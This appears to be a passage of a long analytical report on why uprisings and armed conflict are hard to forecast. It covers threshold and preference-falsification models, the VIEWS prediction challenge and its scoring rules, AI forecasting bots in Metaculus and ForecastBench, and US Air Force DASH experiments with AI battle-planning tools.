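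Researchers have since built a model that forecasts the next day's protest activity during the uprising. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) concludes that the revolution followed "highly structured and predictable patterns" and that recent state violence was the best predictor of escalation. The model was trained on data from the uprising itself, so it could not have been used in May to predict the uprising.

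No public forecast of Nepal's 2025 protests can be found. In September 2025 a ban on 26 social media platforms set off protests, and the prime minister resigned on 9 September after a crackdown, according to International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025). At least 73 people died. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Understanding the Structural Roots of Nepal’s Gen Z Movement* argues that early-warning systems need to look beyond immediate signs of conflict to the underlying political and economic conditions. That is reasonable advice, but those conditions change slowly and would not have shown that protests would start in September. Weeks later, protests over power cuts and water shortages drove out Madagascar's president. It is unclear whether any public system had forecast that.

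Serbia's government fell much more slowly. Jamaica Gleaner's *Groundswells of youthful energy topple entrenched gov’ts* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two years of student-led protests that ended when the country's leader, Aleksandar Vučić, conceded defeat in an election in October 2026. For most of that time, it would have been easy to forecast more protests. But the movement began after a concrete canopy collapsed at a railway station in 2024 and killed 16 people, which no one could have predicted from records of past protests.

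## Why uprisings are hard to foresee: a crowd with thresholds

The canopy collapse in Serbia led to two years of protest, but few fatal accidents do. Whether anger spreads depends partly on how people react to one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how much can depend on a single person. He assumed that everyone in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in.

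In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before joining in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

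Granovetter describes the process with one equation:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so one rioter becomes two. In the second, F(1%) is 1%, so the riot stops at one rioter.

Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. He varied its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. The final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation approaches 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100.

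Chance can also decide the outcome. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0%, and a further 14% chance of containing exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, while others drawn from the same population may produce a large riot.

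### When people hide their thresholds

Under a repressive government, people have good reason to hide how ready they are to rebel. The economist Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification in *Sparks and prairie fires*. In his model, people weigh the rewards of siding with the stronger camp against the discomfort of lying about what they believe. If the opposition starts to look stronger, the most discontented people switch first. Their switch makes the opposition look stronger still, which brings over less discontented people.

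Kuran measures a country's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the shift a revolution would bring, minus the size of the push needed to start it. Both sizes are shares of the population, weighted by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a villager in a remote area. Three of his examples start from the same position.

| | Public opposition today | Apparent opposition needed to start a revolution | Public opposition afterwards | Revolutionary potential |
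|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0% | No amount is enough | 0% | 0 |
| Country B | 0% | More than 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Country C | 0% | More than 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

Someone who counted protests or critical posts would find none in any of the three countries. An ordinary survey might not help either, because people who fear the police may hide their views from a pollster as they do from their neighbours. A system such as EMBERS, which relies on posts and news, would have little useful data on country C until people had begun to switch.

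Kuran's historical cases show that well-informed people can badly misjudge such a country. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the shah would fall. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

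Kuran also argues that the French and Iranian revolutions began partly because their governments had eased repression, which made it safer to speak out. A forecasting tool that treated fewer arrests as a sign of calm would have lowered its estimate of the risk while the risk was rising.

### Four things people call "chaos"

People often call uprisings chaotic. They may mean that small differences can have large effects, that uprisings are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, that some information is hidden, or that event sizes have a heavy tail. Each of these affects forecasting differently.

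Granovetter's crowd is sensitive to small differences, but it isn't chaotic in the strict sense. Nobody leaves the riot after joining, so the number of rioters can only rise and must settle within 100 steps. Anyone with an exact list of thresholds could forecast the result perfectly.

A chaotic system also follows fixed rules, with no chance involved. It stays within bounds but never settles into a steady state or a repeating cycle, and two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially on average:

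gap after time t ≈ δ × e^(λt)

Here δ is the gap at the start, and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which it grows. In a chaotic system λ is positive, though the formula applies only while the gap is still small. Now let δ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the present, and Δ the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful when δ × e^(λT) = Δ, and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

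T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Halving the initial error replaces δ with δ/2:

(1/λ) ln(2Δ/δ) = T + ln 2/λ

Doubling the precision of the initial measurement extends the forecast horizon by ln 2/λ, the time an error takes to double, however precise the measurement already was. Suppose errors double every two days and the forecaster can tolerate an error 128 times the initial one. The error reaches that limit after seven doublings, so the horizon is 14 days. Measurements twice as precise would extend it to 16 days, but extending it to 28 days would require measurements 128 times as precise.

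Nobody appears to have shown that a society is chaotic in this sense. To do so, researchers would need a long and precise record in which the society returned to nearly the same state many times, so that they could measure how fast its paths then diverged. Monthly counts of protests in newspapers are far too short and inaccurate for this. Random shocks would also make two similar months turn out differently, even in a society that wasn't chaotic. Without values for λ and δ, the formula can't give a forecast horizon for any country. (Chaos is at least possible in a modified version of Granovetter's model. If people went home when the crowd grew too large, the number of rioters could rise and fall without ever settling.)

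Country C might follow very simple rules and still be hard to predict, because observers can't see people's true opinions. Someone who knew those opinions could see how close the country was to revolution, and one leaked survey could improve the forecast a great deal. In a chaotic system, by contrast, each doubling of precision extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time.

A distribution of event sizes has a heavy tail when most events are small and a few are enormous. For example, if protests ten times as large are ten times as rare, then out of 1,000 protests with at least 100 people, about ten will have at least 10,000 and one will have at least 100,000. Past records are then a poor guide to how large the next protest could be. But some things can still be predicted when the tail is heavy. City populations have a heavy tail too, and it is easy to forecast which city in a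 country will be the largest next year.

### The argument that no tool could forecast some uprisings

Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, applied his theory to the fall of communism in eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would inevitably go on surprising the world. He made a similar argument about the Arab uprisings in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*. The argument that some uprisings are beyond any forecasting tool needs four premises:

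1. Small differences in who joins a protest can decide whether it becomes an uprising.
2. Under repression, nobody can measure those differences precisely enough in advance.
3. Nobody can predict the incidents that set off protests.
4. Nothing else that an observer could measure would reveal the outcome.

The first premise holds in Granovetter's model, but he did not test the model on real crowds, and a small change to it can remove much of the sensitivity. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance, about 3% on average, of acting against their threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.2, the value at which Granovetter had found the jump. Without the added randomness, participation spread to nearly everyone in about a quarter of crowds of 100 and stalled in the rest. With it, participation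 spread to nearly everyone in all of them within 25 steps, because someone eventually acted against their threshold and filled the gap. Crowds of 1,000 got there within ten steps, while crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

But Macy and Evtushenko found that randomness made the outcome harder to predict in crowds with too few instigators. These crowds reliably stayed quiet without randomness, but some rioted when it was added. A quiet country under repression is probably closer to this case, and Macy and Evtushenko suggest it may help explain the Arab uprisings and the Soviet collapse.

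An uprising also involves more than one crowd. Granovetter cites a study that counted over 1,850 separate incidents during five days of rioting in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965. If each of ten gatherings independently has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, the chance of at least one large riot is 65%. Forecasting for a whole country may therefore be easier than forecasting for one public square, although real crowds influence one another. The first premise is plausible for some uprisings, but nobody knows for how many.

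The second premise is strong for countries close to tipping. Suppose 1,000 people honestly reported their thresholds, and the pollster knew that the true average was 25. The estimate of the standard deviation would still have a margin of error of about 0.5. An estimate of 12.2 would be compatible with 11.7, at which about three people in 100 riot, and with 12.7, at which nearly everyone does. But if the estimate were 9, the pollster could safely rule out a mass riot.

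Repression also doesn't hide all private opinion. Kuran mentions in the notes to *Now out of Never* that communist Czechoslovakia polled its own citizens and told the pollsters not to show the results even to friends. Pollsters can also protect respondents by using a list experiment, in which half of them see four harmless statements and the other half see the same four plus "I support the opposition". Everyone says only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% support the opposition, and almost nobody has had to reveal their own view. This measures private opinion, but not how many others each person would need to see in the street before joining.

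The historical surprises are weaker evidence for the second premise than they seem, because Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people. He accepts that observers anticipate some major changes. A fair test would also include revolutions that observers expected, whether or not they happened.

Kuran illustrates the third premise with the start of the Russian Revolution in Petrograd in February 1917. People were queuing in the streets because of rumours of a food shortage, a large factory complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were marching to celebrate Women's Day. The regiments that normally protected the tsar were away at the front, and their inexperienced replacements fell apart when they met the crowd. Probably no tool could have predicted this combination a year ahead.

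But in a country that is ready for revolution, an uprising doesn't depend on one particular incident. If there is a 5% chance each month of an incident serious enough to start an uprising, there is a 71% chance of at least one such incident within two years. The unpredictability of incidents therefore limits forecasts of when an uprising will start much more than forecasts of whether one will.

The fourth premise is the weakest because it covers every kind of data and every future method. A tool's failure shows only that this tool did not find a useful signal. There is some evidence that signals exist, at least for armed conflict. The news topics that Mueller and Rauh tracked helped to forecast outbreaks in previously peaceful countries. Some topics became less common before an outbreak, so a tool might learn from a drop in coverage.

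The argument therefore convincingly explains why the dates of some uprisings were hard to foresee, but it doesn't show that estimates of risk are useless. Nobody can apply it to a particular country in advance either, because they would need to know how close the country was to an uprising.

### Evidence from social media and conflict research

Researchers have measured the limits of prediction most thoroughly on social media, where they can record far more than in an uprising. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times Twitter users would share a post. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. The models could use only information available before each tweet went out.

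Martin and colleagues scored the models with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect forecasts score 1. The best model scored 0.42 on all the tweets and 0.48 on those with complete data. The user's past success alone scored almost as well as all the information combined, and the post's content was nearly useless. Since more information barely helped, they suspect that much of the remaining variation is chance, though they accept that better data or models might explain some of it.

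They then simulated a network of seven million users. Posts spread from user to user like a disease, and the forecaster knew who had posted first and how infectious each post was. When all posts were equally infectious, R² was 0.93 for realistic levels of infectiousness. When infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each one. This was probably because the more infectious posts reached larger and more variable audiences. In another simulation, where the forecaster had only estimates of infectiousness, increasing the error in those estimates from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

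Martin and colleagues think the limits are probably lower still in other social systems, because data on them are worse. That is a reasonable guess about what forecasters can achieve in practice, but worse data don't make the system itself more random. Joining an uprising can also get a person killed, whereas sharing a post carries little risk, so we can infer little about the limit for revolutions from the size of the limit on Twitter.

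*Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) compares two imaginary worlds. In "skill world", success depends almost entirely on measurable qualities, so near-perfect prediction is possible in principle. In "luck world", even the best possible forecaster does no better than predicting the average every time. Real activities lie in between. In one study, mobile phone users were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, which makes a person's whereabouts fairly easy to guess. But Hofman and colleagues say that, apart from some special cases, nobody has worked out the theoretical limit on how accurately a complex social system can be predicted.

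They also show how easily researchers can disagree about how predictable something is. Using the same Twitter data and the same simple model, one researcher could choose a subset of posts, measure AUC and call the predictions extremely accurate, while another could measure R² on all the posts and report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained.

Conflict researchers have not settled this either. Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asks whether forecasts of war fail because of poor models and data, which researchers can gradually improve, or because some aspects of conflict will always be unpredictable. He proposes research to separate the two explanations. Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, are more pessimistic. According to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, they think prediction is possible only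 within a very limited scope, because world history is so complex and the data are poor. Better records would reduce only the second of these obstacles.

### Weather, probabilities and the risk of tipping

Weather forecasts keep improving even though weather is chaotic. The horizon formula allows this, since every reduction in δ extends T a little. But meteorologists also have known physical laws, good measurements and daily feedback on their forecasts, and researchers who study unrest have nothing comparable. Unlike a storm forecast, a forecast of an uprising can also change the outcome, because a government that expects one may arrest its likely leaders.

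A probability can be accurate even when no one can forecast the date of an event. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that predicted the spread of individual posts poorly, with an R² of only 0.34. When its developers compared average predicted and actual spread for posts of a given kind, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

Something similar may be possible for war. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* checked forecasts made in 2011 against the conflicts of 2010 to 2018. It found them reasonably accurate, though less so for minor conflicts than for major ones, and they missed some regional shifts.

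Checking a probability takes many comparable cases, and uprisings are rare. Suppose a tool gives each country in a group a 2% chance of an uprising each year, when the true chance is 4%. Over 100 country-years, the expected number of uprisings is four, rather than the two the tool predicts. Four uprisings would not show that the tool was wrong, because at least that many would occur about one time in seven even if the chance were 2%. Over 500 country-years, 20 uprisings instead of the predicted ten would be fairly strong evidence of an error, but with 20 countries that takes 25 years. By then the causes of uprisings may have changed.

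Estimating how close a country is to tipping may be easier than predicting when it will tip. Foresters can similarly measure how dry a forest is without knowing where lightning will strike. For an uprising, the equivalent measure is Kuran's revolutionary potential, and calculating it requires knowing people's private opinions and their readiness to act on them. List experiments could supply part of this if pollsters repeated them regularly, but the governments most at risk have the strongest reasons to forbid them.

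Some ecosystems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, which can be another kind of warning. Looking for this in a country would require frequent, consistent measurements of unrest after each shock. Counts of newspaper reports are a poor substitute, especially if the government censors the papers during a crisis. An estimate of the risk would also be hard to check. A country with a true 5% chance of an uprising each year still has a 36% chance of going 20 years without one.

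## Forecasts tested on future events: the VIEWS challenge and AI forecasters

The strongest test of a forecast is to submit it before the event, as the EMBERS team did. This rules out the kind of leakage that inflated the scores of several civil war models, because nobody knows the outcome yet. The scoring rules can still be too generous, as they were for EMBERS.

Testing on future events is more important for large language models than for older tools. Developers can cut off a statistical model's training data at a chosen date, but a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, which may include news reports about the event it has to forecast. If a model trained in 2025 gives a high probability that Sheikh Hasina would lose power in August 2024, the answer may come from those reports.

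*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that instructing models to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably reproduce real ignorance. The study therefore used a conflict that began after the models' training had ended, but this works only until developers train the next models on reports of that conflict. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a more lasting solution, a test that continually adds questions about future events. Its other reason for using future events is that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their models' accuracy.

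### The VIEWS challenge

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project based in Oslo and Uppsala that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. The teams had data up to April 2024 and submitted their final forecasts that June. They predicted the number of conflict deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, for every country or for squares about 55 km across covering Africa and the Middle East. The organisers also asked for forecasts for 2018–2023, which supplied more data but are weaker evidence because the outcomes were already public.

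Each forecast had to be a probability distribution, meaning a probability for every possible number of deaths. A single expected number can hide the risk of a massacre, because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths. Single-number forecasts also tend towards zero, because 87% of country-months and about 99% of square-months have no recorded deaths.

The main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), treats a distribution as a long series of yes-or-no questions. Will there be more than zero deaths? More than one? More than two? For each question, the scorer takes the gap between the forecast probability and the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and squares it. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better:

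CRPS = Σ (P(more than x deaths) − A(x))²

Here P is the forecast probability, A(x) is the answer, and the sum runs over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of exactly 100 deaths and a 90% chance of none. P is then 10% for each of the first 100 questions. If nobody dies, the score is 100 × 0.1² = 1. If 100 people die, it is 100 × 0.9² = 81.

The next table compares four such forecasts. The last column is for a hypothetical place where 100 people die in one month out of 100 and nobody dies in the other 99.

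| Forecast chance of 100 deaths | Score if nobody dies | Score if 100 die | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 81 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The correct forecast, 1%, has the best average score, but it is only 1% better than forecasting peace with certainty. Forecasters can improve their scores more by working out which places are at risk. If the same total risk were concentrated in a tenth of places, each with a 10% chance of 100 deaths a month, a forecaster who knew which places they were would average 0.90.

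The correct probability wins because CRPS is a "proper" score, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they believe. The Brier score, the usual measure for a single yes-or-no question, shows why. It is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the answer. If the true probability is p, its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when q = p.

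VIEWS also uses a version of the log score, which depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The basic score is a penalty equal to −log₂ of that probability, so the penalty is 1 point for an event given a 50% chance, 6.6 for one given 1%, and 10 for one given 0.1%. The penalty for an event given no chance would be infinite, which the organisers prevent by grouping death tolls into 11 ranges and adding a small probability to each.

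### Hard-to-beat baselines

The organisers compared the teams' models with several simple baselines. One forecasts zero deaths everywhere, and another forecasts the same number of deaths as in the latest month. A third, which they call "conflictology", treats each of the past 12 months in a country as equally likely to repeat. If 11 of those months had no deaths and one had 60, then for each future month it forecasts a one-in-12 chance of 60 deaths.

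On country forecasts for 2018–2023, conflictology had an average CRPS of 49, against 57 for forecasting zero deaths and 158 for a baseline that repeats the latest month's figure. Most of that 158 comes from 2023. Hegre and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor results in 2021–2023 to new wars, but this can't be the main reason in 2023. An all-zero forecast's score equals the average number of deaths, which was 54 per country-month that year. The baseline scored 679, so it must have forecast far too many deaths, probably because it missed the end of the war in Ethiopia. Fighting there was intense in October 2022, the last month in the data, and a truce followed in November.

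PRIO, the Oslo institute that launched the challenge, reported in February 2025 that conflictology was leading the live rankings at both country and local level, so no team had beaten it overall in the first months of real forecasting. Conflictology can never predict an onset, because it forecasts zero deaths for any country that had none in the past year. A tool can evidently top such a ranking without being useful for early warning.

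Twelve months of outcomes are now available, but the organisers' full evaluation, planned for autumn 2025, does not appear to have been published, so there is no settled count of how many entries beat the baselines. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model ranked first of all contributions at the local level, but does not say whether it beat conflictology.

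They do give detailed results for earlier years. Their model first estimates the chance that anyone will die in a square, then the likely number of deaths if someone does.

| Year | CRPS of the best baseline | CRPS of the model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1443 | 0.1300 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1068 | 0.1010 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1230 | 0.1180 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9279 | 0.9246 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1311 | 1.1274 | 0.3% |
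| 2023 | 0.2234 | 0.2147 | 3.9% |

The model won every year, but its lead was smallest in 2021 and 2022, when a few enormous death tolls dominated the score. To test whether such small margins mean anything, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts and moved a share of the correct ones to the wrong squares. Misplacing 10% of them worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. The model's average lead of 0.007 is therefore a real but modest gain, equivalent to forecasting roughly three or four more of every hundred violent square-months in the right place.

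The model still forecast sudden escalations poorly. In one grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it gave a chance of violence below 1%, and a significant number of people then died. The model never rules out violence entirely, but it gives every quiet square a small chance, which doesn't show where violence is likely to break out. It was also better at forecasting where people would die than when. The first VIEWS contest, which asked for forecasts of changes in the number of deaths, had a similar result. A forecast of no change beat most of the entries on common measures, and even advanced models missed outbreaks in previously peaceful places. According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, models also failed to predict when violence would jump between regions that do not border each other.

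### AI forecasters in 2026

VIEWS entrants mostly used statistical models trained on conflict records. Some newer forecasters are built on general language models and can attempt almost any question written in plain English. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which these "bots" compete against people.

A bot consists of a language model and a "scaffold", the ordinary software that directs it. A typical scaffold gives the model the question and its exact rules, has it search recent news, prompts it to consider how often similar events have happened, and asks for a probability. It then repeats the process several times and combines the answers. Suppose five runs put the chance that a government will fall by June at 3%, 4%, 4%, 6% and 30%, the last because the model misread an old article. The median is 4%, so the mistake does not change the result. But if all five runs rely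 on the same false report, combining them does not correct the error.

Metaculus listed combining forecasts among the best practices of bot makers in 2025, along with reviewing a bot's reasoning on past questions and revising its instructions. Its later *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* of 39 developers concluded that the scaffold makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models.

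AI forecasters have improved quickly over the past year. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 20 August with a bot first and a person second, so the order was still changing late in the contest. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

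A separate Metaculus series compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
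| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 (questions from May to August) | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could still be several points better, but a true gap as large as the 20 points of mid-2025 is very unlikely.

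The tie involved only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An intelligence service buying a forecaster would therefore need the track record of that particular system.

ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, had concluded that models had probably reached parity with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

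Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters are given the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entrants. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. A program that copied the price would have done as well as any forecaster on these questions, but very few possible uprisings have a market price to copy.

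### Results on conflict alone

An AI forecaster could score well overall and still be weak on conflict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that ForecastBench generates some of its questions from databases, including ACLED's records of political violence. The data for a separate conflict score therefore exist, but no such score seems to be public. There also seems to be no public comparison of bots and professionals on questions about war and unrest alone. So it is unknown whether AI forecasters do better or worse on conflict than on company results or elections.

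The accuracy of AI forecasts may vary between conflict zones. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines gaps in language models' knowledge of different zones. A model's training data probably includes far more text about Ukraine than about a border district of Chad, and a news search may find little to fill the gap. Officials might also learn the most from warnings about the districts with the least coverage.

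Academic studies of conflict mostly use past cases. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests language-model forecasts on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model receives 60 days of evidence and must predict whether deaths in the next 14 days will exceed 130% of their recent level. They did in 21% of cases, so always answering "no" would be right 79% of the time. The cases run from late 2023 to early 2026, so if a model's training data cover part of that period, they may include some of the outcomes. All five countries were already at war, so good results would be evidence about forecasting escalation, not the onset of war. A second set of 300 cases covers 12 other countries, including Poland and Belarus, where onset would be the more relevant question.

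### What success in a tournament validates

A tournament is a fair way to rank forecasters because they all answer the same questions. A hit rate alone is weak evidence of skill. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise.

Organisers look for questions whose answers are uncertain and whose wording is clear enough to settle the result without argument. They usually want the answer within months. Metaculus gives two typical examples from spring 2026: how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. Success on such questions validates a bot only for short-term questions that someone has already thought to ask.

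A warning service has to warn of events that nobody has asked about. In January 2024 a tournament might well have included a question about who would win Bangladesh's election, but it was much less likely to include one about whether a dispute over job quotas would bring down the winner by August. A bot that could have answered the second question well would have given no warning unless someone had asked it that question.

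Software can reduce this problem by answering the same questions about every country every month. VIEWS already does this, and an AI forecaster could too, at a modest cost. Monthly questions about five kinds of crisis in 200 countries would total 12,000 a year, compared with 297 in the spring tournament. An organisation could record all the answers in advance and score them, including those on countries that seemed quiet.

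A fixed list still covers only the kinds of event chosen for it. Hasina fell from power in the second month of the VIEWS forecasting period, but the challenge counted only deaths in "state-based" conflict, which generally means fighting between a government and an organised armed group. The shooting of unarmed protesters belongs to another category in the same data, so a perfectly accurate entry could have forecast almost no deaths in Bangladesh that summer.

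Tournament scores also give little reward for getting small risks right. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% loses an average of 0.1², or 0.01 points. One who says 1% when the true probability is 2% loses 0.01², or 0.0001 points, a hundredth as much. Yet the second error halves the expected benefit of preparing for a crisis. The log score is better suited to rare events because it penalises the second error about a fifth as much as the first. A bot could still win on questions with probabilities between 20% and 80% while being unreliable below 5%, where most forecasts of uprisings and coups belong.

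### Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk

Checking such small probabilities takes many forecasts. Suppose a service gives each country in a group a 1% chance of a crisis, and a critic thinks the true chance is 2%. One hundred cases would do little to show who is right, as in the earlier example of a 2% and a 4% risk of an uprising.

After 1,000 cases, the expected number of crises is 10 if the service is right and 20 if the critic is. Chance typically moves these totals by about three or four, so their likely ranges now overlap much less. The two sides could agree in advance that 15 or more crises will count in the critic's favour. That rule would give the wrong answer about 8% of the time if the service is right and 10% of the time if the critic is.

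The standard formula for planning such a test gives a similar number:

n = (1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.84 × √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the stated risk and p₂ the suspected one. The factor 1.96 keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct forecast to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a wrong one. For 1% and 2%, n is about 980. A service that makes one forecast a year for each of 50 countries would need about 20 years to make that many. Telling a 1% risk from a 10% risk takes only about 25 cases. A service can therefore validate broad bands such as "very low" and "high" long before exact percentages.

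These figures assume that the cases are independent, but conflicts cluster in space and recur over time, as Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, and several of the competing teams took into account. Refugees, weapons and fighters cross borders, and protesters copy one another. If countries come in groups of m neighbours, and the correlation between any two outcomes in a group is ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as

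n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1. A crisis in one country then raises the chance in each neighbour from 1% to about 11%. The 1,000 cases are worth only about 526 independent ones, and the 20-year test takes about 38 years. If crises always spread to all ten countries, 1,000 cases would be worth only 100. The same applies to the 157,320 local forecasts that each VIEWS entry makes for a single year, because a few wars account for much of the violence.

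AI forecasters are also hard to test on rare risks because their makers revise the scaffolds between tournaments and replace the underlying models as soon as better ones appear. Each new version will probably be better on ordinary questions, and a season of a few hundred questions can confirm this. But it starts with no record of its own on 1% risks, and its makers will have replaced it long before it has forecast a thousand independent cases.

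## How armed forces test and approve decision aids

An air force needs to know whether its planning software works before a war starts, so it has to test the software in staged combat. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Development teams wrote software for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force compared the software's output with people's work.

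### The DASH experiments

In the second experiment, DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write tools for choosing the best available weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that some of the software's plans were not completely viable. The faults were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and catching that mistake takes time and some knowledge of sensors.

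The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be right, since people's plans have faults too. Henley also says that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be faulty at 70% and 600 at 90%. An officer who needs a minute to check each solution can check only 60 in an hour. In practice, therefore, the figure that matters is the accuracy of the few solutions the software ranks highest, which the Air Force has not published.

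DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those made by people. People took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

The public accounts say little about who judged the plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* says only that the Air Force evaluated them. Neither account gives the criteria or the number of plans, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap unless there were very few plans. But 97% is the best tool's score, and picking the winner after the test inflates that score. If six tools would each get 90% of plans right in the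 long run, and each submitted 30 plans, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got 29 or more right (97%). Testing the winner again on new problems would give a score without this inflation.

The 48% should be interpreted just as carefully, because an experienced staff doing its own job would probably have scored higher. Some of the problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, but others were well outside most participants' experience, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put people under time pressure and gave them unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use.

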